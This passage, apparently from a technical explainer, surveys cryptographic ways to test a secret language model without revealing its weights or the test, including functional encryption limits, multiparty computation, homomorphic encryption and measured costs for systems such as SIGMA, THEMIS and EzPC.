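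A simulator that has to succeed almost always therefore needs C ≥ q, or C ≥ qm if each key returns m bits. The ciphertext has to grow at least in proportion to the number of early keys, so a scheme with fixed-length ciphertexts cannot support an unlimited number of early keys. De Caro and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a single key with a long output. If the key's function stretches a short seed into a long pseudorandom string, the ciphertext has to be at least as long as that string.

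The proof assumes that pseudorandom functions exist. Rejecting this assumption does not avoid the impossibility, because any ordinary functional encryption scheme can be used to build a pseudorandom function, as Barhoush, Mehta and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Feasibility of Simulation-Secure Quantum Functional Encryption*. De Caro and colleagues also showed that, with unlimited keys and ciphertexts, the impossibility holds even if the simulator can inspect the attacker's code and the attacker must choose all its keys and plaintexts at the same time.

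### How far 1,000 questions are from the limit

The seed in this proof corresponds to a model's weights, and the inputs correspond to prompts. None of these papers applies the bound to a language model, but the calculation is simple. If each of the 1,000 questions has its own key, which reveals only whether the answer is right, the evaluator gets 1,000 bits. The example model's ciphertext has at least 1.28×10^11 bits, so evaluators would have to run 128 million such tests, all with different questions, before the results totaled more bits than the ciphertext. If one key returns only the total score, which takes about ten bits, they would need 12.8 billion tests.

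Longer outputs reach the limit sooner. An answer of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries up to about 16,600 bits, so 7.7 million complete answers would reach it. A key that returned all the output probabilities at 80 positions for each of 1,000 questions would reach it in a single test. The theorem rules out a general scheme for unlimited keys, but it does not rule out one bounded test, or thousands of them.

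A language model's answers are also far from random, so in practice they might fit into fewer bits. A general scheme can't rely on this because it has to accept every plaintext, including one that computes a pseudorandom function. Restricting the scheme to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, probably wouldn't help, since a large enough transformer with suitable weights could compute such a function.

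Both proofs show that no efficient simulator can reproduce the attacker's view, so nobody can prove a scheme secure under the simulation definition. They don't give anyone a way to steal a model, because the attacker in them decrypts only what its keys permit and checks the result. Agrawal, Koppula and Waters suggest that useful kinds of security may exist between the simulation and indistinguishability definitions but be hard to define.

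The counting argument does not apply to indistinguishability-based security, because the referee in the guessing game always encrypts a real model. A developer who chooses this kind of security could allow unlimited keys, but would have to accept the weakness shown in the permutation example.

### Publishing first and issuing keys afterwards

The pseudorandom-function proof works only if the attacker has its keys before the ciphertext appears. If the developer publishes first, the simulator can store each answer in the new key itself, so the flag construction by De Caro and colleagues supports unlimited late keys. For each early key, the construction reserves a slot in the ciphertext where the simulator can store that key's answer, so the ciphertext grows with the number of early keys, as the lower bound requires.

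This is close to the convenient arrangement, as long as the developer publishes the encrypted model before anyone receives a key. Releasing a second version under the same public parameters would be a problem, because every key already issued would work on it and count as an early key. Running Setup again for each release avoids this, but evaluators then need new keys for each version. The holder of the master key must stay available to issue keys, so only the weights can go offline. The construction also needs a general scheme that already passes the guessing game for unlimited late keys, and the only known ways to build one require very complex cryptography.

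### A fixed number of keys

A scheme with a collusion bound q can be built from much more ordinary cryptography. Amit Sahai and Hakan Seyalioglu built one for q = 1 from Yao's garbled circuits. A garbled circuit is an encrypted computation that someone can run once. Each input bit has two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1, and someone with one label per bit can compute the output but learns nothing else.

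Suppose a test f takes t bits to describe. Setup creates 2t ordinary key pairs, two for each bit position. To encrypt M, the developer garbles a circuit that takes the description of f and outputs f(M). The developer then encrypts each of the circuit's input labels under the matching public key. The function key for f consists of the t private keys that match its description. In the variant by Agrawal, Koppula and Waters, a random oracle also lets the evaluator request its key after seeing the ciphertext.

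Two keys can break this scheme. The keys for the descriptions 000…0 and 111…1 together contain all 2t private keys, so anyone who has both can assemble the key for any other function, including one that returns the weights.

*Functional Encryption with Bounded Collusions via Multi-Party Computation* (Gorbunov, Vaikuntanathan and Wee, 2012) showed how to combine many copies of the one-key scheme into a scheme that stays secure against someone who holds q keys. Suppose the plaintext is a list of numbers M_1, …, M_n and f is a polynomial of degree D in them.

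1. Setup creates N independent copies of the one-key scheme.
2. For each M_j, the developer picks a random polynomial μ_j of degree T with μ_j(0) = M_j. This is Shamir's secret sharing, in which any T values of μ_j at other points reveal nothing about M_j. The developer also picks a random polynomial ζ of degree DT with ζ(0) = 0, to hide everything except the result.
3. Under copy i, the developer encrypts the shares μ_1(i), …, μ_n(i) and ζ(i).
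4. The function key for f contains one-key keys for a random selection of DT + 1 copies. Copy i reveals P(i) = f(μ_1(i), …, μ_n(i)) + ζ(i).
5. P has degree at most DT, so DT + 1 values determine it, and the evaluator can work out P(0) = f(M).

If two evaluators' selections both include copy i, that copy may break and reveal its shares. Gorbunov and colleagues choose N large enough that the selections for all q keys overlap in at most T copies, and T shares reveal nothing about the plaintext. The full scheme also adds fresh randomness for each key. A language model is not a polynomial of manageable degree, so for general functions the keys compute a garbled version of f(M), which is much simpler to compute, and the evaluator recovers f(M) from it.

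In the 2012 construction, the work of encryption grows with the fourth power of q. *Optimal Bounded-Collusion Secure Functional Encryption* (Ananth and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) gives a scheme whose ciphertext grows linearly with q, assuming only ordinary public-key encryption. For q = 20, the factor falls from 160,000 to 20. Growth noticeably slower than linear would be a major result even under the weaker indistinguishability definition, because it would yield indistinguishability obfuscation, which is powerful enough to build much of the rest of cryptography.

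A developer can't see which evaluators pool their keys, so the cautious choice of q is the total number of keys it will ever issue. One key that covers all 1,000 questions adds 1 to that total, while a separate key for each question adds 1,000. In *Dynamic Collusion Bounded Functional Encryption from Identity-Based Encryption*, Garg, Goyal and colleagues call it a major drawback that earlier schemes fix q at Setup. In their dynamic version, the encrypting party picks q for each ciphertext, so a developer could set q to 20 for one model and 200 for the next without changing the public parameters.

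The size of the computation is a bigger obstacle than q, because ciphertexts built this way grow with the circuit that computes f. As a rough estimate, the example model performs about 8×10^9 multiplications per token. At 256 gates per 16-bit multiplication and 32 bytes per garbled gate, the multiplications alone take about 65 terabytes per token. A test with 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each would need more than six exabytes, although the model itself fits on a memory stick. Agrawal, Koppula and Waters mention a one-key scheme by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues whose ciphertexts do not grow with the circuit, but it requires stronger assumptions, and the evaluator would still have to run the whole model under encryption.

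### What random oracles change

With a random oracle, the simulator can also put information into the oracle's answers, so short keys no longer limit it. Boneh and colleagues used this to achieve simulation security, with no limit on the number of ciphertexts or keys, for identity-based encryption and other schemes in which the function checks only a public label.

Papers disagree about whether random oracles make full simulation security possible for general functions. Agrawal, Koppula and Waters proved in 2018 that, even with a random oracle, no scheme for pseudorandom functions is simulation-secure for unlimited ciphertexts and keys. De Caro and colleagues had claimed in 2013 that a random oracle could turn any general scheme that passes the guessing game into one with that level of security. Barhoush and colleagues cite the 2013 paper as having achieved full simulation security.

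When Agrawal, Koppula and Waters pointed out the conflict, De Caro and colleagues replied that they had already found a problem with their theorem. They revised it to assume a stronger scheme, one for "circuits with random oracle gates", where the function being evaluated can itself query the oracle. Agrawal, Koppula and Waters then showed that no such scheme can exist. The revised theorem may well be a valid implication, but its premise is false, so the remark from 2026 is wrong for general functions.

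The 2018 attacker has to prevent the simulator from sending information through the oracle. It first encrypts random seeds and decrypts them with its keys, then decrypts the challenge ciphertext with a small fraction of those keys, recording the oracle queries made in both steps. It decrypts with the remaining keys using only these records and fills any gaps with random values. In the real experiment, a large share of these decryptions are correct with noticeable probability. The simulator could store information in only a few oracle answers after it learned the outputs, so it again has too little space, even though some errors are allowed.

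Random oracles do help when q is fixed. Agrawal, Koppula and Waters used them to build a scheme for general functions that is secure for unlimited ciphertexts and a bounded number of keys, including "late" keys, which are issued after the ciphertexts appear. The table summarises simulation security for general functions.

| Ciphertexts | Early keys | Late keys | Without a random oracle | With a random oracle |
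|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Fixed number | Unlimited | Possible from a general scheme that passes the guessing game | Possible from the same ingredient |
| Unlimited | Fixed number | Fixed number, at least one | Impossible | Possible |
| One | Unlimited | None | Impossible | Impossible |
| Unlimited | None | Unlimited | Impossible | Impossible |

Once a developer replaces the oracle with an ordinary hash function, the impossibility results in the fourth column apply again. Agrawal, Koppula and Waters mention secure hardware tokens or a blockchain as other substitutes, but evaluators would need to rely on a device or a network to decrypt.

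### Quantum keys and ciphertexts

Quantum cryptography can do some things that ordinary computers can't, such as make money that nobody can forge. Barhoush and colleagues therefore asked whether quantum ciphertexts and keys could avoid these barriers, and found that they mostly can't. They proved three results.

Simulation security is impossible when one key is issued after many ciphertexts, and the proof relies on no unproven assumption. As in the classical proof, the attacker encrypts many random bits and later requests a key that reveals them. The quantum version adds a proof that a quantum key can't hold more of these bits than its size allows, even though describing a quantum state can take far more numbers than it has qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits).

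Simulation-secure functional encryption is also impossible for one ciphertext and many function keys issued before it, if ordinary public-key encryption exists. Suppose each function key returns an encryption of the plaintext under a different public key. The simulator receives n encryptions of the same message and must produce a single ciphertext that yields all of them. It cannot distinguish these from encryptions of n unrelated messages, so its ciphertext would have to encode n unrelated messages, which it is too short to do.

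The remaining result concerns succinct schemes, whose ciphertexts do not grow with the largest function they support. For these, the impossibility holds even with one ciphertext and one early key, assuming that certain pseudorandom quantum states exist. Barhoush and colleagues showed that a random state of n qubits, compressed into n − k qubits and then recovered, matches the original with an average fidelity of only about 2^(−k), where 1 is a perfect match, so removing even one qubit reduces the fidelity to about one half.

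Their table of what is possible in the quantum setting looks like this:

| | One ciphertext, one key | Many ciphertexts, one key | One ciphertext, many keys | Many ciphertexts, many keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early keys only | Possible | Possible if the function key is classical | Impossible | Impossible |
| Late keys allowed | Possible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Succinct scheme, early keys only | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

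The entries for "late keys allowed" cover attackers who can request keys both before and after publication. They don't settle the case that suits a developer best, with one ciphertext, at most one key requested before publication and many after. De Caro and colleagues showed that this case is achievable with ordinary computers, and Barhoush and colleagues leave its quantum version open. The impossibility results hold even if only the developer can encrypt, and an informal argument extends them to ordinary functions such as a test score. A developer therefore gains little by waiting for quantum hardware.

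### Attackers who cannot store everything

The impossibility proofs assume an attacker can keep its keys and ciphertexts. Barhoush and colleagues also studied the bounded storage model, which limits the attacker's memory. Their main tool is disappearing grey-box obfuscation, in which the sender transmits a scrambled program as a long stream. The recipient can run the program while the stream passes but not afterwards. Grey-box security means a simulator with unlimited computing time but only a limited number of queries to the program could reproduce what the recipient learns.

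In one scheme, the function keys disappear after transmission. An evaluator could download the encrypted model at any time, then compute the score while its key streams in. This scheme provides simulation security for one ciphertext and many keys. In another scheme, the ciphertexts disappear instead, so security holds for many ciphertexts even if a key that could fully decrypt them is released later.

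If the attacker's ordinary memory is limited, only candidate constructions of the tool exist, and they are secure only against attackers with at most about the square of the memory an honest user needs. A construction that limits the attacker's quantum memory instead needs no unproven assumptions. Honest users then need no quantum memory, but the parties must send each other quantum states. An attacker that can save a complete classical stream to disk can run the program again later, so each stream has to be longer than the attacker's storage. This is a poor substitute for downloading a file, because disk space is cheap and the evaluator would have to be online to receive such a long transmission.

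### Obfuscating the model itself

Program obfuscation is another way to let someone evaluate a model while the developer is offline. It rewrites a program so that people can run it but not understand it. Under the strongest definition, black-box obfuscation, people with the rewritten program can learn no more than they could by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method achieves this for every program.

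Their proof uses two programs that share random secrets a and b. Program C returns b on input a and 0 on every other input. Program D takes another program, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b. Anyone with the code of C, however scrambled, can run D on it and get 1. Someone who can only choose inputs to C and D and see the outputs has almost no chance of finding a, and so can't distinguish C from a program that always returns 0. Agrawal, Koppula and Waters note that later work extended the impossibility result to the random oracle model.

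The theorem depends on contrived programs and does not rule out obfuscating a language model. But even perfect obfuscation would suit the developer badly, because anyone who downloaded the obfuscated model could use it without limit, although its weights would stay secret. With functional encryption, an evaluator can compute only the functions for which it has keys.

Indistinguishability obfuscation is weaker, guaranteeing only that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Like the guessing game, this guarantee alone gives little assurance that the weights stay hidden if few sets of weights answer every prompt identically.

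A functional encryption scheme that passes the guessing game with unlimited keys can be used to build indistinguishability obfuscation, and such a scheme can be built from the obfuscation and some standard tools. In one construction, the function key is an obfuscated program that contains the decryption key, decrypts the model internally and outputs only f(M). For years, every candidate for indistinguishability obfuscation relied on new and doubtful assumptions. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction from assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded. Their result showed that general functional encryption schemes can exist in principle, but the known constructions are far too slow for a language model.

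### Functions with usable schemes

Practical functional encryption exists for much simpler functions. In an inner-product scheme, the plaintext is a list of numbers w_1, …, w_n, and a key for y_1, …, y_n reveals w_1·y_1 + … + w_n·y_n. The plaintext could be a small linear model, such as one that estimates loan risk, and each key could hold the details of one applicant. Quadratic schemes also allow products of two secret numbers, so they can handle a single network layer whose outputs are squared and then added up with known coefficients.

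Even for a linear model, these schemes don't return a test score. Counting correct answers requires comparing each output with a threshold, which is not a linear function, so the evaluator would see the model's raw output for each applicant. If the model has n weights, an evaluator with keys for n linearly independent inputs could calculate all the weights by solving a set of linear equations. Encryption can't prevent this, because the schemes are designed to reveal those outputs.

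Many of these schemes use bilinear maps, which can multiply two hidden numbers but not three. Boneh and colleagues identified this limit as the obstacle to richer functions in 2011. Cubic functions are a barrier because a sufficiently compact scheme for them, combined with certain simple pseudorandom generators, would produce indistinguishability obfuscation.

A transformer is far beyond this limit. Its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, multiply three quantities that all depend on the previous layer, and also apply non-polynomial functions. Even if a developer replaced those functions with plain multiplication, the degree would at least triple in every layer. After 32 layers, which is typical for a model with 8 billion parameters, the degree would exceed 3^32, or about 1.9×10^15, while the schemes fast enough to use today support only degree 2.

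### The evaluator's test remains exposed

All these schemes are designed to protect the model, and the ordinary public-key ones do not hide the test. Boneh and colleagues suggest that hiding the function may be possible if encryption requires a secret key. Such schemes exist for some simple functions, but they hide the function f from whoever holds the function key. In an evaluation, the evaluator holds that key and already knows f, having written the test. The evaluator needs to hide f from whoever issues the key.

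The issuer has good reason to inspect f, because it must not issue a key for a function that returns the weights. The evaluator and issuer could instead run a joint computation in which the evaluator enters f, the issuer enters the master key, and the protocol releases a function key only if f has an approved form. Both parties then have to be online for every test. If the developer is willing to do that, it can enter the weights instead of the master key and compute the score with the evaluator directly. The counting proofs don't apply to this approach, because each new test brings new messages.

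## Computing the score jointly: secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption

If the developer stays online for every test, the counting proofs no longer apply, and simulation-based security becomes achievable for any evaluation function. The messages in a joint computation are used for only one run, with the model and test already fixed, so the simulator receives the score before it has to generate any messages.

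Andrew Yao's two-party protocol, for example, uses garbled circuits. The developer garbles a circuit that takes the weights and the test as input and outputs the score, then sends it to the evaluator with the labels for the weights. The evaluator also needs the labels for its questions, but can't say which ones without revealing the questions. It gets them by oblivious transfer, which lets a receiver choose one of two messages without learning anything about the other or revealing its choice to the sender. The evaluator then runs the circuit and reads off the score, 712.

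A simulator given only the evaluator's test and the number 712 can build a fake garbled circuit that always outputs 712. The evaluator has only one label per input bit, so it can't tell the fake from a real one. A second test needs a new garbled circuit, which the simulator can fake in the same way. Each test adds traffic, and the developer can refuse any test.

### What the general theorems promise

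Yao showed in 1986 that two parties can securely compute any function a computer can evaluate efficiently, and Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson extended the result to any number of parties in 1987. The meaning of "secure" depends on how many parties are corrupt and how they behave.

If everyone is semi-honest and oblivious transfer is possible, each party's input stays secret even when all the others pool their records. To handle malicious parties, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson had each party prove in zero knowledge, at every step, that it had followed the protocol. If most parties are honest, they can finish the computation without the cheaters, and everyone gets the result. Otherwise the general guarantee is security with abort, which means that a cheater learns nothing extra and can't falsify the result, but can see its own output and then stop the run before the others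 get theirs.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of MPC protocols, defines an honest majority as t < n/2, where n is the number of parties and t is the number of corrupt parties the protocol can withstand. With only a developer and an evaluator, n = 2 and the only meaningful choice is t = 1, so an honest majority is impossible. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties cannot toss a fair coin if one of them may quit, so no two-party protocol can guarantee fairness for every function.

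In a model test, the harm from a party quitting early depends on who gets the score. A developer that sees it first could let a score of 712 through but quit if the score is 412 and blame the network. If only the evaluator receives the score, the developer must decide whether to quit before knowing the result. Adding an auditor as a third party would restore the honest majority as long as at most one of the three cheats. In the usual protocols of this kind, however, any two of the three could pool their data and read both the model and the test.

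### Multiplying a secret weight by a secret input

Yao's circuits work bit by bit, which is slow for the billions of multiplications in a language model. Most systems for large models use secret sharing, which operates on whole numbers instead of single bits. The example below uses arithmetic modulo 100, where only the last two digits count, but real systems use much larger moduli.

To share the weight w = 7, the developer keeps a random number, 60, and sends the evaluator 47, chosen so that the two sum to 7 modulo 100 (60 + 47 = 107). The 47 alone reveals nothing about the weight. The evaluator shares its input x = 5 the same way, keeping 77 and sending 28. The parties can add shared numbers without exchanging messages, because each adds its own shares.

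The parties multiply using a Beaver triple, named after Donald Beaver, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. They hold shares of all three before the test starts. Here a = 3, b = 4 and c = 12.

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of w, and its share of b from its share of x.
2. The parties exchange these differences and add them up. Both now know that w − a = 4 and x − b = 1.
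3. Since w = a + 4 and x = b + 1, the product is wx = ab + 4·b + 1·a + 4·1 = 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35.
4. Nobody calculates this sum openly. Each party applies the formula to its own shares of a, b and c, and one of them, here the developer, adds the final 4·1.

| Value | Developer's share | Evaluator's share | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 60 | 47 | 7 |
| x | 28 | 77 | 5 |
| a | 91 | 12 | 3 |
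| b | 30 | 74 | 4 |
| c | 55 | 57 | 12 |
| w − a (opened) | 69 | 35 | 4 |
| x − b (opened) | 98 | 3 | 1 |
| wx | 70 | 65 | 35 |

The evaluator learns nothing about w from the opened 4, because each possible weight matches exactly one value of the mask a, and all values of a are equally likely. If the weight is 7, then a was 3, and if the weight is 50, then a was 46. A simulator can therefore substitute a random number for each opened value. The masking fails if the parties use the same mask for two different weights. With a = 3 for the weights 7 and 9, they would open 4 and 6 and reveal that the weights differ by 2.

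The triples can come from a dealer, a third party that sees neither the weights nor the questions. The dealer must not collude with either side. For example, if the dealer told the evaluator that a = 3, the evaluator could add the opened 4 and recover the weight. The developer and evaluator can also make the triples themselves, using oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption, but this takes more computation and communication.

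The basic form of this method is secure only against semi-honest parties. Both sides hold shares of the score at the end of the test, so a cheating developer could add 100 to its share, and the evaluator would reconstruct 812 instead of 712. Protocols in the SPDZ family, which the same survey lists among those for a dishonest majority, attach secret check values to the shares so that the other party notices such changes. The check values do not reveal whether the developer entered the wrong model at the start.

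### From one product to a transformer layer

A network layer multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights, and the triples work for whole tables too. The parties start with a random table A, a random list B and their product. They open the masked weights W − A and the masked inputs X − B, then finish the calculation on their own shares. In Llama-3-8B, a public Meta model about the size of the example model, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights requires 16.8 million multiplications per token. Each weight can keep the same mask throughout the test, so the parties open the masked table only once, then open 4,096 masked inputs for each token.

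*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running transformers on secret data. It reports that such a matrix multiplication takes a single round of messages during the run. Softmax, normalisation and activation functions take many rounds, and exchanging those messages takes up most of the running time. Without encryption, the matrix multiplications take most of the time.

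Softmax turns scores z_1, …, z_n into positive numbers that add up to 1, by computing e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n)). Normalisation divides by a square root, and activation functions apply a curve or a cutoff to values. None of these can be computed with a short series of additions and multiplications. Even checking whether a shared number is negative is difficult, because a party that holds the share 60 can't tell without the other share whether the sum passes 100. The two parties have to work it out in several rounds without revealing the number.

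For one token of Llama-3-8B with 512 tokens of context, the attention layers need 32 × 32 × 512, or about 524,000, exponentials. The activation functions need another 14,336 × 32, or about 459,000, evaluations. Together, these nonlinear operations number fewer than a million, but under secure computation they can take more resources than the 8 billion multiplications by weights.

SIGMA, a 2024 system, speeds up these steps with function secret sharing. The parties reveal a value with a random mask added, and each evaluates its key from the dealer on the masked value. The two results are shares of the correct answer, but the keys are large and work only once. SHAFT, a more recent system, computes softmax in a fixed number of rounds, but according to *SecMoE* (2026) it also relies on a trusted dealer.

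Secret sharing makes the marks easy to total. Each party adds its own shares of the 1,000 marks z_i, and the parties then reveal only the sum. But private inference systems are usually built for a user who wants to read the model's reply. An evaluator who used one unchanged would see every answer, so the joint computation has to include the grading if f is to return only a score.

### Who holds the key in homomorphic encryption

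With homomorphic encryption (HE), one side, usually the developer, computes on the evaluator's encrypted prompts, which replaces most of the messages between the two sides. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) describes the set-up for a small neural network. The client, here the evaluator, generates all the keys and keeps the secret key, the only one that can decrypt the result. It sends the server its encrypted input, a public key and evaluation keys. The server can use these keys to compute on the input but not to decrypt it.

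This arrangement hides the test well but does not automatically hide every weight. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the client looks up its tokens in the model's embedding table before encrypting them. That table contains about half a billion of the model's 8 billion weights. Fan and colleagues treat all the weights as public, but a developer with a secret model would have to keep the table and do the lookup under encryption. The small random errors in a returned ciphertext can also depend on the weights, so the developer should mask them with extra noise before sending the result.

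The developer can instead encrypt its weights under its own key and send them to the evaluator, who runs them on unencrypted questions. The developer never receives the questions, but only the developer can decrypt the score, so the evaluator has to request the decryption and trust the result. The evaluator could also submit an encrypted piece of a weight and claim that it was the score. If the developer releases only whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, each false request can leak up to ten bits. This arrangement is also slower because, after the first layer, both the weights and the intermediate values are encrypted, and multiplying two ciphertexts takes more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number.

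If a third company hosts the test, the developer and evaluator can create a joint key and each keep one part. The host then computes on encrypted weights and encrypted questions. Neither party can decrypt anything alone, so they have to cooperate to decrypt the score. However, the host still has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts throughout the computation.

Recent systems for language models mostly use the first arrangement with an encryption scheme called CKKS, which packs many numbers into one ciphertext and adds or multiplies them all at once. A ciphertext can go through only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server must refresh it with a slow operation called bootstrapping. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports that bootstrapping took 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds that a graphics processor (GPU) spent on one layer of Llama-3-8B.

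Nonlinear functions use up the budget quickly. CKKS has no division, so a server approximates 1/x through a long series of multiplications. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSETTA* that nonlinear steps accounted for more than 70% of the time Cachemir needed to generate a token. ROSETTA switches to another scheme, TFHE, for some of these steps. TFHE handles one number at a time but can look up a function's result in a table. On an ordinary processor, switching to TFHE reduced the time for one reciprocal from 45.5 to 4.8 seconds. TFHE would be a poor choice for the many exponentials in softmax, which CKKS can compute together, so ROSETTA chooses a scheme for each operation.

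Fan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the system they started from, where linear steps took about 76% of the time for one layer. That system repeatedly converted the weights into the format that CKKS requires. By reusing converted weights and arranging the numbers differently, they cut the time for a 128-token prompt from 1,651.9 to 366.4 seconds. Storing all the converted weights would avoid the repeated conversion, but in Cachemir they occupy hundreds of gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the original model.

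Many systems combine the two techniques, using HE for the linear steps and MPC for the others, but converting between them adds overhead. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reorganised the computation to need fewer conversions and reported running 1.3 to 9.8 times faster than earlier hybrids.

These shortcuts can change the model under test. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 40 approximate the original model, 14 modify it and only seven run it exactly. Yu, Ding and colleagues compared how much two methods raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For Llama-3-8B, ROSETTA raised it by 1.6% on average, while PEGASUS, an older method with coarser lookup tables, raised it by 30%. For Qwen2-7B, PEGASUS raised it by 266%. An evaluator using PEGASUS would be testing a noticeably worse model than the one the developer sells. Even a small average change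 could alter individual answers, so the parties should first run some public questions with and without encryption and compare the results.

### What one token costs

The table shows the time and traffic for one generated token. The figures for PUMA, SIGMA and BumbleBee come from the review by Das and colleagues. All six systems assume semi-honest parties.

| System | Model size | Time | Traffic | Who takes part |
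|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | 7 billion | 164 s | 2.1 GB | Three servers |
| SIGMA (2024) | 7 to 13 billion | 23 to 38 s | 12 to 19 GB, plus 255 to 419 GB of keys | Two parties and a dealer |
| BumbleBee (2025) | 7 billion | 832 s | 5.6 GB | Two parties |
| Cachemir (2026) | 8 billion | 97 s, or 490 s in a later test | Encrypted input and output | Client and one GPU server |
| ROSETTA (2026) | 8 billion | 311 s | Encrypted input and output | Client and one GPU server |
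| THEMIS (2026), by Fan and colleagues | 8 billion | 366 s, with a 128-token prompt | Encrypted input and output | Client and one GPU server; weights public |

These times do not rank the systems, since Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 pairs among their 62 systems was directly comparable. SIGMA's time, for example, excludes preparing and delivering its keys, while BumbleBee's covers the whole computation. NEXUS, another HE system, needs about 52 seconds per token when it handles 32 queries together, but about 28 minutes for a single query.

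Cachemir's developers reported 1.61 minutes per token, but the ROSETTA team measured 8.16 minutes when it reimplemented Cachemir on the same type of GPU. Three people worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the fivefold gap. Both teams added up the times of separate parts of the computation, whereas Fan and colleagues ran all 32 layers in sequence. The Fan paper still has placeholders where the perplexity of the encrypted run should be, so the effect of encryption on the quality of the answers is unknown.

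Das and colleagues counted only four systems that protect against malicious parties, compared with 55 that assume semi-honest behaviour. They also noted that most systems leave the length of the input visible, so the developer might learn how long each secret question is unless the evaluator pads them all to the same length.

Some much faster systems shuffle or split the data instead of encrypting it. In 2026, Das and colleagues reported severe attacks on these systems, including one that recovered weights hidden by shuffling. Other systems are fast because they solve a different problem. With *Maverick* (2026), a laptop can use Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model, at 7 to 15 tokens per second by sending the linear operations to a server and checking the results. That figure is for verification only, with no privacy for the prompt, and Llama 4's weights are public, so it doesn't show that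 a developer could keep a model's weights secret at such speeds.

### Tests on real models

Microsoft researchers tried joint evaluation in medicine, where hospitals can't easily share patient data and companies don't want to share their models. Microsoft's *EzPC* describes the trial and the open-source framework it used, also called EzPC. The framework translates ordinary machine-learning code into MPC protocols, so its users don't need to know cryptography. In the trial, Stanford University researchers had a 7-million-parameter model that detects lung diseases in chest X-rays, and a research centre called CARING had 500 labelled patient images.

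The two sides measured the model's accuracy without exchanging the model or the images. Each image took 15 minutes on two ordinary cloud machines, about 3,000 times longer than without encryption. The test ran for five days and cost less than $100. With more machines, they could have processed all the images at once and finished in 15 minutes. Microsoft calls the test the first secure validation of a production-grade AI model.

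Rajore and colleagues later used EzPC for language models in their benchmarking platform, TRUCE. Besides this joint computation, TRUCE supports evaluations in which the developer runs the model behind an API, the evaluator runs an openly available model, or the test is run by a trusted third party or in an enclave.

The model's owner and the test's owner must both agree to each run. TRUCE issues a certificate for that run only, which the parties use to identify each other and encrypt their connection. After the run, TRUCE posts the result on a public leaderboard.

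Rajore and colleagues tested EzPC using SIGMA on two cloud machines, each with an H100 GPU, linked at 24 gigabits per second. They timed ten samples for each model. The table below compares their results with an unencrypted run by a trusted third party, and its last two columns are calculated from their measurements.

| Model and test | Unencrypted, per sample | With EzPC, per sample | Slowdown | EzPC traffic per sample |
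|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, judging the sentiment of sentences | 0.00137 s | 1.322 s | 965 times | 0.8 GB |
| Airavata, language understanding in Indian languages | 0.00832 s | 12.157 s | 1,461 times | 15.1 GB |
| Llama2-7B, predicting the last word of a passage | 0.05298 s | 12.269 s | 232 times | 38.6 GB |
| VGG16, recognising images | 0.00055 s | 0.329 s | 598 times | 0.3 GB |

Llama2-7B took about 12 seconds per sample, compared with 15 minutes for the X-ray model, even though it has a thousand times as many parameters. Better protocols account for only part of this improvement, because the later test also used powerful GPUs and a protocol that needs keys from a dealer. Das and colleagues found that headline speed-ups throughout the field had the same mixture of causes, and that none came from better cryptography alone.

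### The cost of 1,000 questions

The Llama2-7B measurement gives a rough estimate of the time and traffic needed for the example test. If each question needs a one-token answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, 1,000 questions take 12,269 seconds, or about 3.4 hours, and 38.6 terabytes of traffic. The same test without encryption takes 53 seconds. A model with 8 billion parameters would need slightly more time and traffic.

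These figures leave out the keys, which take a lot of storage and a long time to deliver. According to Das and colleagues, SIGMA needs 255 gigabytes of keys per query at the lower end of its range, or 255 terabytes for the whole test. Delivering them over a link like TRUCE's would take about 24 hours, seven times as long as the test. The dealer can send them in advance, but each party has to store its keys until the test begins.

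Longer answers require more time and traffic because the model generates one token at a time. If every token needs as much of both as the first, answers of 100 tokens would take about two weeks and 3.9 petabytes of traffic, not counting the keys. The parties can shorten the time by using more machines, but the traffic stays the same.

A fast connection is also essential. At 100 megabits per second, the traffic for one question would take about 51 minutes, and a test with 1,000 one-token answers would last more than a month. The parties could avoid this by renting machines in the same data centre, as Rajore and colleagues did. But a cloud company that can read the memory of both machines can combine the shares and recover the weights and the questions. The parties would then have to trust that company, although the protocol is meant to remove the need to trust anyone else.

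HE needs far less traffic but more computation. At 366.4 seconds per prompt, THEMIS would take just over four days to produce one token for each of 1,000 questions on a single GPU, even without protecting the weights. Ten GPUs would cut this to about ten hours.

A one-off test of the example model is therefore slow but feasible, especially if the answers are short. Testing the largest models is much harder. Das and colleagues found that since 2024, no system with conventional protection had run a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Systems that ran larger models relaxed the protection, for example by encrypting only part of the computation. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they estimate between about two minutes and four hours per token, compared with tens of milliseconds without encryption. For 405 billion parameters, the range is about six minutes to 23 hours.

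These estimates are for models 5 and 31 times the size of the largest anyone has measured, so only the order of magnitude is reliable. At the fastest rate, 1,000 one-token answers from the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 32 hours and require 1.4 petabytes of keys.

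## Running the test inside attested hardware

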